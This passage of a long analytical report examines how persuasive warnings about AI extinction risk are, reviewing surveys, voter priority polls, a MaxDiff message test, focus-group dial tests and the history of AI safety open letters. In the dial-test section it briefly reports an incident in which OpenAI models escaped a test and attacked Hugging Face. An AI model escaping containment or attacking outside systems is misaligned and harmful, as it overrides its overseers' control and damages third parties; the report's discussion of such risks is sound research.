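| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
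| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. But the 20 per cent who moved down were two people, too few to support an explanation. The pattern among the others is more convincing, though the survey asked about familiarity only after the talk, and an hour of new arguments could have made people revise their estimate of how much they had known beforehand.

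The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the median estimate was 50 per cent. AI researchers gave 5 per cent in 2023 in answer to a similar question, although theirs did not tell them to assume unimpeded development. The audience's self-selection makes it hard to apply the result to other people, but it would not by itself make estimates rise during the evening.

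Because the study had no control group, politeness could explain the shift in answers. People who have just heard a guest argue for a high number, and then see the same question again, can guess which answer would please him. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting hypothesis than if people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down. That makes luck a poor explanation, but politeness would produce the same ratio as persuasion. Soares's roles add to this concern, since he was the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study. Allocating seats by lottery and giving the losers the same survey at home would have supplied a control group.

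Confidence in the estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. That may well be right, but people can also become more confident after hearing a one-sided case, and Kestin's questions only partly balanced the case presented that evening.

### Shorter arguments, articles and videos

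In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a similar before-and-after test with news articles and videos. Among 500 American and Dutch participants, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had more effect than articles. The Observatory also reported that awareness increased in 26 to 64 per cent of participants, depending on the item. This measure counted anyone who moved AI down the list of dangers as unaffected, so it could not detect a backlash. The test again had no control group.

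In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans each read one short argument about AI risk and gave their p(doom) before and after. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same introduction about AI threatening humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. Reassuringly, it was among the worst at raising their risk estimates, but much of what such surveys record as persuasion must be noise.

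In the small first round of the AI Impacts survey, each argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their risk estimates, seven raised them and twelve did not change them. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later rounds, and estimates rose overall. The difference matters because, outside the survey, most people who hear a warning also hear someone dismiss it.

The answer format also affected estimates. People gave lower ones when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made small numbers seem reasonable. The Harvard survey had only one option below 5 per cent and four above 40 per cent, so its format may have encouraged high answers both before and after the talk. AI Impacts calls its polls "small and scrappy", and they are best read as a warning that survey method can affect answers.

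Asking people directly whether a text has changed their minds produces much larger apparent effects. In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 people each read one of four explainers, which took about three minutes, and 79 per cent said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson calls the finding "definitive", but a pilot like this can't be, because twenty of the participants were his friends and family, there was no control group, and the answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". In AI Impacts, 65 per cent gave the same estimate twice, which suggests that people overstate how much a text has moved them. A story about a gradual loss of control scored highest of Wilson's four explainers, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

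Article-length texts do have an effect in studies with a control group. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI and were randomly assigned to read nothing more or to also read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks. The article on risks lowered expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, education and other areas by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the article on benefits raised them. It also slightly increased support for federal regulation, while the article on benefits left that support unchanged. The article on risks mostly covered present harms such as surveillance and mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about warnings of extinction. The researchers also excluded people who rushed through an article, but could not do the same in the control group, which had no article to read.

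In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, 9 per cent of those who read a frightening article about AI catastrophe rated existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of a control group. A more hopeful version raised the perceived risk less.

### Experts and conservatives

Specialists have more settled views, which a short reading may do little to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts to read. Three were warnings, including a measured one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a dramatic one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it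 no more than the magazine article did.

Field attributes this to two worldviews that resist change, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The beliefs within each worldview do tend to go together, but the study may also have been too small to detect a change. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found could easily go unnoticed in groups of that size.

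Field also suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation is weak (−0.23, or about 5 per cent of the variation), and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

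The messenger seems to matter to some audiences. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups recorded their reactions to scripts as they listened. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By August, Engagious had replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and future risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

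Engagious gives no figures for the change, and it altered other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some listeners less defensive. Still, in the AI Impacts polls, an appeal to expert opinion raised estimates less than any other argument, which gives some support to the idea that authority persuades poorly. One reader suggested this was because the appeal mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent, and many participants had started with a higher number.

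### Why people reject the warning

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and one explanation could contain several.

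| Reason for disagreeing | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it is not sentient | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Someone who thinks this might still support strict rules for AI, and a better explanation of how AI could escape control would not answer their objection. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3 per cent compared with 27.8 per cent), and climate change came up often.

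Other objections depended on what AI could do in 2023. One person dismissed the danger because Siri could not reliably take dictation. Another argued that companies clearly control their models, since they can filter out illegal and sexual content. The break-ins of July 2026 are direct evidence against the second argument, and the first is also less convincing now. Repeating the survey would show whether such people have changed their minds or found new reasons. Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations, in which case they would still disagree after those reasons no longer applied.

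### Whether the effects last

None of these studies retested its participants weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but experiments on other political subjects have found faster decay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a steeper drop. The effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at follow-up, and the effect of talking to a human persuader fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

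If the Harvard audience forgot at similar rates, the average rise of 6.4 points would shrink to less than 3 points, and possibly to less than half a point. This estimate is rough because an evening lecture differs from a chat about politics, and extinction may be harder to forget than a tax proposal. People who follow the news also hear a warning repeatedly, which could renew its effect, along with replies that could cancel it. An experiment that gave people both sides over several weeks and questioned them a month later would much more closely resemble what happened in September 2026.

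Even a lasting belief may not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built around existential risk have failed to produce sustained mobilisation.

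## Why extinction ranks low among public priorities and which messages prompt action

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that "exactly one-quarter" of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent of the sample, or some 60 people, who did both, roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely.

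Rounding matters a lot when the remainder is this small. A published 27 per cent could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5, and if the 25 is also rounded, the remainder is between 1 and 3 per cent. The proportion of believers who rank AI highly could then be anywhere from one in 26 to one in nine.

The same figures imply that about two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI (4 of the 6 percentage points) did not call extinction likely. AI was a priority for about 5 per cent of voters who did not call extinction likely and about 7 per cent of those who did. Because the figures are so heavily rounded, the poll cannot show whether believing extinction is likely makes a voter more likely to prioritise AI.

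Jain's headline that these believers "don't care" is too strong, because someone who can choose only two issues could still care a great deal about a third.

### How AI compares with other issues

Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. *Most Important Problem* has no separate line for AI. The closest category, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1 per cent in both August and September 2026, and less in most of the preceding months. In September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent inflation and 10 per cent immigration.

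Gallup's September surveys usually cover the first half of the month, so some people probably answered before Jacob Coxon's resignation on the 8th. The question is also about the country today, so extinction, a future danger to all humanity, would be an odd answer. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might just say "unemployment".

The pattern extends beyond America. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, report that the public considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

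AI received higher percentages in polls around the November 2026 midterm elections, but it did not rank higher among issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in which 35 per cent named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy and 69 per cent for health care. Respondents could name as many issues as they liked, which explains most of the gap between this 35 per cent and The Argument's 6 per cent.

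| Survey | Date | How people answered | AI or technology | A higher-ranked issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Two top issues | 6% | – |
| Gallup | September 2026 | Most important problem, in their own words | 1% | Government, 30% |
| AP-NORC, reported by EconoTimes | 8–12 October 2026 | Any number of issues important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
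| Gallup, reported by EconoTimes | 1–19 October 2026 | Issues "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data centres) | Iran, 47% |

The economy also ranked first in Hartig's (2026) *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, and the economy, health care and the war with Iran led in Saad's (2026) *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. In April, 93 per cent of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected inflation and the cost of living to be among voters' three most important issues, while 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be.

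None of these surveys measures how highly voters prioritise extinction. A voter who names AI may be thinking of jobs, chatbots or electricity bills, so the figures are best treated as an upper limit on the priority given to extinction. The data-centre results suggest that many voters have local concerns in mind. Thirty per cent of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of those who voted opposed having a data centre built in their community.

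Public concern about AI looks much higher when pollsters ask about it directly. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders covered, eight in ten adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but they didn't have to give up anything else to say so. When people have to rank AI against other issues, they usually put the others first.

### Fear of death, exponential growth and personal reference

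Trippenbach and colleagues asked why years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement by late 2025. They offered three psychological explanations but acknowledged that they were extrapolating to AI from research on other subjects. Nobody had tested the explanations in experiments on AI risk.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and by playing down or avoiding the reminder. Trippenbach and colleagues note that cancer patients and their families are reluctant to talk about dying, and cite a study of advertising in which reminders of death made people more resistant to change. They expect most people to notice a slogan as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

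The evidence for terror management theory is weaker than that account suggests. Many Labs 4, a replication project run across many laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the theory's standard experiments, though its supporters dispute how to interpret the failure. The theory also fits poorly with The Argument's poll, in which voters had just called the danger likely rather than dismissing it. For the theory to explain their priorities, they would have to accept the idea when a pollster raises it and push it away at other times.

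Some evidence in the same paper also counts against a general aversion to death. Public interest surged over the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose deaths news reports linked to chatbots. The paper also lists *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a sensible reply, but in making it they concede that people will engage with mass death when they can picture it.

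Another explanation is that people consistently underestimate exponential growth. Suppose something doubles from 1 to 2 in six months. A person who expects the same gain every six months will predict 7 after three years, whereas continued doubling gives 64. Many experiments have found this bias, even in highly educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic.

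People do underestimate exponential growth, but it is unclear whether this bias explains why they rank extinction low. Many people who doubt *AI 2027* understand the arithmetic but question whether progress will keep compounding, and experts disagree about this too. The bias could still explain why people who believe AI could cause extinction give it low priority, if they imagine extinction as generations away. Pollsters could test this by asking them when they expect it. If those who expect extinction within ten years rank AI as low as those who expect it in a hundred, the bias is not the reason.

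The third explanation is that runaway AI has no connection to anyone's own experience. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Extending this from memory to political action is a considerable leap, but some evidence supports it. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with news of Raine's suicide.

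Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are a rough guide, because they shift with bursts of news and don't show who will act. But polling on work supports the same conclusion. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year when AI became far more capable at office work. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

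Most voters work in neither industry, though, so they may have been moved by seeing a harm happen to somebody, whether or not it could happen to them. Jain makes a similar point about abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

In its survey, Seismic also identified a large group it calls World Guardians, who would number about 31 million across the five countries. They feel that their own jobs are less exposed to AI, but they are nearly twice as likely as the average person to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. They vote at high rates and sign petitions. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend them as one of the two easiest groups to reach, which suggests that people need not feel personally threatened to be mobilised.

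Personal reference is still the best supported of the three explanations, particularly if it includes harms that people have seen happen to others.

### Weak beliefs, powerlessness and competing worries

A simpler possibility is that many respondents who call extinction likely do not seriously believe it. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction can still tick "likely". The SmarterArticles blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that a truly convinced majority would have produced huge petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters. It cites an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, in which 53 per cent of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is nearly double The Argument's 27 per cent eight months later. Differences in wording and sample may account for the gap, but firm convictions should not vary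 so much with the question.

Gallup left AI off the list of 16 worries in its March 2026 survey, so respondents couldn't choose it. The essay is therefore wrong to treat AI's absence from the list as a sign that the public isn't worried about it.

Asking the same people twice would be a much better test of whether individuals have steady beliefs. Suppose 27 out of 100 people say "likely" in each of two interviews. If they are all firm believers, the same 27 will say it both times. If everyone instead has an independent 27 per cent chance of saying "likely" in each interview, only about 7 will say it both times (0.27 × 0.27 = 0.073). The national total is the same in both cases, so a steady total in repeated polls doesn't prove that individuals have steady beliefs.

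Inaction alone is poor evidence of weak belief, because a person can be sincerely afraid and see nothing they can do. Respondents in Seismic's research described AI as something that happens to them. Forty-two per cent thought AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they do. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this to a wider sense of grievance. Wealthier people trust institutions more and are more optimistic about AI, while poorer people tend to see it as another part of a system that works against them.

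They think campaigners can use this grievance, but it could just as well lead to resignation. Participants in their own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Powerlessness also predicts different responses from weak belief. Someone who believes in the risk but feels powerless should give the same answer in every interview, and should become more willing to act on learning of a step that might work. Someone with no real opinion has less reason to change.

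AI risk also competes with other issues, and voters who can pick only a few priorities have to drop one to make room for it. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) describes growing gloom over the economy and the conflict with Iran in the weeks before the midterms. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war.

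Even a frightened voter may have had little reason to base a vote on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling it. Fear of AI can hardly affect a choice between two candidates who look the same on the issue, though Mousicos suggested just before the election that it could steer the result. Crowded priorities and similar parties probably explain much of the gap, without any special theory of how people think about death or exponential growth. They don't explain why AI in particular gets crowded out, and the most likely additional reason is that it lacks visible, familiar harms.

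### How the message test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues ran a message test on 20 and 21 October 2025 to study what campaigners could say to a public that ranks extinction low among its priorities. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length so that none would do better just because it contained more.

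They then recruited 1,063 Americans through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They wanted to find messages that would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

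This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), avoids a weakness of ordinary ratings, where people may give everything four stars out of five. It is also efficient, because picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

The simplest way to turn such choices into scores is to subtract the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Here is an invented example, with one participant, three rounds and one message per theme:

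| Round | Messages shown | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs, children, weapons, extinction | Jobs | Extinction |
| 2 | Jobs, inequality, weapons, extinction | Jobs | Inequality |
| 3 | Children, inequality, mental health, extinction | Children | Extinction |

Jobs appeared twice and was picked as best both times, so it scores (2 − 0) / 2 = +1. Children was picked as best in one of two appearances and scores +0.5. Weapons appeared twice and mental health once, and both score 0 because neither was picked as best or worst. Inequality scores −0.5. Extinction appeared three times and was picked as worst twice, so it scores (0 − 2) / 3 = −0.67.

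In the test, messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did very well and had the most consistent scores of any theme. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, strongest among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Extinction came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

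The scores are relative, so they don't show whether a message would move anyone to act. In the example, jobs would have scored +1 whether the participant was willing to sign a petition for all six messages, including the one about extinction, or was moved by none of them. One message has to come last in every round. Replacing the jobs and children messages with duller ones would raise extinction's score without persuading more people to act.

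The test also did not measure behaviour. Participants had no chance to sign a real petition or call an office, and people are poor at predicting what will move them to act. The focus groups raise a specific doubt about the winning theme, because participants who worried about their jobs seldom saw politics as the remedy.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested only three messages about extinction, which is few for such a broad subject. One mental-health message, in which a user says that an AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the score for its whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better-written extinction messages might likewise have done better, although the study found that theme mattered more than style. The result is good evidence that in October 2025 most Americans, given no other information, found short statements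 about jobs and children more compelling than short statements about extinction. We don't know whether this still holds after the events of 2026.

### What happened when the danger had an example

The focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026, known as dial tests, looked at a longer message instead of a single line. Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and it recommends a script in this order:

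1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, illustrated by the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Specific rules that the government could adopt.

Engagious planned from the start to earn trust by raising everyday concerns before catastrophic risks, but it did not foresee that it would also need a real example. The catastrophic risks stopped sounding like fearmongering once the August script replaced warnings from technology executives with a real incident.

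This fits the idea that extinction lacks a familiar reference point, and it suggests that campaigners can supply one. It also helps reconcile the dial tests with the message test. A bare sentence about extinction does poorly against one about children, but people may accept the same idea more easily after several minutes of material that includes a real case. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test before the incident happened.

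But the dial tests were much less rigorous. Engagious doesn't give a sample size, and every group heard the problems in the same order, so it's unclear whether the opening on jobs and children helped or whether the incident would have worked as well alone. People can also find a risk plausible without ranking it above inflation.

Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" "AI is dehumanizing" worked better as a message than the claim that AI makes people dumber. That claim failed because users did not think AI was making *them* dumber, although they worried about its effect on children.

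In the July round, participants supported all six proposed rules, including safety tests by the Department of Energy and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If this finding holds, campaigners for those rules don't need to warn of extinction. Campaigners would need that warning mainly for demands that are hard to justify on other grounds, such as a long pause or a ban on superintelligence.

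### Blunt warnings or everyday harms first

Much of the dispute over strategy comes from that difference in demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. They think a law against harmful chatbots for teenagers would leave the main danger untouched, and a public that had heard only about chatbots would have no reason to ask for a halt to superintelligence. People who expect everyone to die therefore have to say so at some point, and waiting leaves less time to act.

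Soares has also urged people who share his fears to state them without embarrassment, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. Someone who hedges heavily seems not to believe in the danger. A campaigner who is deeply worried about extinction but talks only about jobs also risks looking manipulative when the audience finds out.

Blunt language can attract attention and change beliefs, but The Argument's poll suggests that belief may have little effect on priorities. Supporters of blunt language can cite the stark posts by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in September 2026, which drew far more attention than July's milder open letter. Soares's talk at Harvard also raised his audience's estimates of the risk, at least for the evening. But suppose blunt warnings convinced a further 10 per cent of voters that extinction was likely. If these voters ranked AI highly as often as existing believers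 do, at one in fourteen, they would add at most 0.7 points to the 6 per cent.

A better argument for bluntness is that a movement does not need to persuade the average voter. MaxDiff averages can conceal a small group with intense feelings. If extinction were the most compelling message for 5 per cent of American adults and the least compelling for everyone else, it would come last by a wide margin, yet that 5 per cent is more than 10 million people. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, but consider its members unusual. They may be right, but a campaign that needs only a few thousand dedicated volunteers can look for unusual people.

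Their own strategy is to start with harms that people already recognise and connect them to rules that also address other risks. Outrage over chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, each of which would also help against a loss of control. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". They offer the comparison as a guide to thinking and don't predict that AI will follow the same path.

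The weakness of this approach is that outrage over a specific harm may not lead to broad rules. Lawmakers could respond to the suicides with age limits for chatbots and do nothing more. Trippenbach and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that industry might dismiss the whole concern as a moral panic. Advocates of the blunt message would say they expect exactly this. Neither side has yet shown that its approach makes ordinary people act, let alone act in favour of the policies it wants.

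### An experiment to choose between them

A large randomised trial could settle more about which messages prompt action than another poll. Each participant would read one of five texts of equal length: a blunt extinction warning, the same warning with the Hugging Face incident, a message about jobs and children, Engagious's full sequence, or something unrelated to AI. Because the incident would appear both with and without the everyday harms, the trial would show whether the order of the sequence matters or the incident accounts for the whole effect.

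Everyone could then sign a real petition for safety testing, sign another for a pause, or use a link to write to their representative, and the researchers would count these actions. A month later, in an apparently unrelated survey, the researchers would ask the same people to name the country's most important problems before mentioning AI.

Such a trial would have to be big, because few people act on anything they read. If 2 per cent signed after one text and 3 per cent after another, the researchers would need about 3,800 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold:

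n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

Five groups would take some 19,000 participants, nearly 18 times as many as the message test had.

The two petitions would matter most for the dispute. If the text on jobs and children won more signatures than the extinction warning for safety testing, and at least as many for a pause, the main remaining argument for bluntness would be candour. If it won signatures only for testing, while the extinction warning led a smaller number of people to sign for a pause and still name AI a month later, each side would be right about which message serves its own goal.

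## Open letters and public statements

Campaigners were choosing between blunt demands and broad appeals long before anyone tested messages, and their open letters show the results. Since 2015, the demands have grown from more safety research to a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. The signatories were mostly computer scientists at first, but now also include unions, churches, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

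### How a letter turns agreement into news

A journalist can easily find another expert to contradict a single worried one, so a statement signed by a thousand experts makes a better news story, especially if they work for competitors. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, thought people should pay attention to the July 2026 letter because its consensus crossed so many bitter rivalries.

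Organisers usually recruit famous names before the release, so that reporters have a headline on the first day. Timing helps too. The July 2026 letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the Future of Life Institute released its 2025 statement with a favourable poll.

People who sign also learn where their colleagues stand. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked for limits on military AI and accused the US government of playing their companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

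Every specific demand in an open letter reduces the number of people who will sign it. Suppose 1,000 people would sign a bare statement of concern, and 80 per cent of the remaining people accept each added clause. After three clauses, 512 would still sign. The people who drop out may matter disproportionately, because the heads of AI companies have the most to lose from a precise demand and are also the signatories journalists most want to see. But a text that nearly everyone can sign gives officials little idea of what to do.

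Readers of an open letter rarely learn who declined to sign it, so they usually can't tell whether a thousand signatories are most of the people the organisers approached or a small minority.

### Early warnings and the reluctance to campaign

In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology might copy themselves out of control. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, much as the United States had given up biological weapons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that only a totalitarian state could enforce so broad a ban. People discussed Joy's essay widely, but he collected no signatures and built no organisation to press his demand.

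For most of the next two decades, people who worked on AI safety addressed researchers and donors more than the public. They gave several reasons. Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement that funded much of this work, argued in "The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas" (2017) that mass media distort complicated ideas and that the distortions are hard to correct. In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a field in which safety researchers and AI companies belonged to one community, which he compared to environmentalists and oil companies going to the same parties. In his account, activism could turn AI researchers against safety work, and it might also hold back the more careful companies while careless ones and China caught up.

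Publicity could also attract people who wanted to build the technology. Sam Altman gave this fear some support in February 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

By then some in the field were questioning the policy of restraint. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (December 2022) that her colleagues had dismissed the idea of slowing AI without examining it properly. ChatGPT, released a few weeks earlier, soon weakened the arguments for restraint, because silence could no longer keep investors from noticing AI and the companies were racing anyway. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of technical research.

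### From research priorities to a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published its first letter on AI in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories recommended "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and attached a list of research topics. The letter mentioned potential pitfalls but not extinction. Signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind. Few researchers had a reason to refuse, because by signing they endorsed their own field and asked for more money to study it.

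Some computer scientists considered the worry premature. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, who had helped to organise the letter, later replied that a better comparison would be moving everyone to Mars without planning what they would breathe. The letter's demand was met, as Musk gave $10 million and within six months the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

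In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and more than 30,000 people eventually did too. The early list included a false signature from LeCun, and the institute had to tighten its checks.

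Those who refused to sign had different reasons. LeCun rejected the letter's premise. Hinton later said he had not signed because China would not stop and a halt would be hard to verify. Altman agreed with parts of the letter but thought it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little and called instead for an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, whose work the letter cited, objected that it focused on hypothetical minds and neglected the people AI companies were already exploiting. The letter did mention propaganda and job losses. Two weeks later, the institute also published proposals for audits, legal liability and the labelling of AI-generated content, which would help with present harms too. This was a reasonable answer to the substance of the objection, although most readers saw only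 the letter.

No six-month pause took place. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He could change those plans at any time, and nobody outside the company could verify them. Google announced the same month that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk launched his own AI company in July. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian that executives had privately said they wanted to pause but felt trapped in a race with each other.

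### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. The 22-word statement calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. A single sentence could also unite people who disagreed about the details of the danger.

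Hinton, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed this time, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Many of the same people considered both texts within ten weeks, so comparing the two is the best available way to see how much a precise demand puts off signatories. It is not a controlled test, since Hinton had left Google in the meantime and a different organisation was asking for signatures. But the three executives could sign the sentence without changing anything their companies did, whereas the letter would have required a change.

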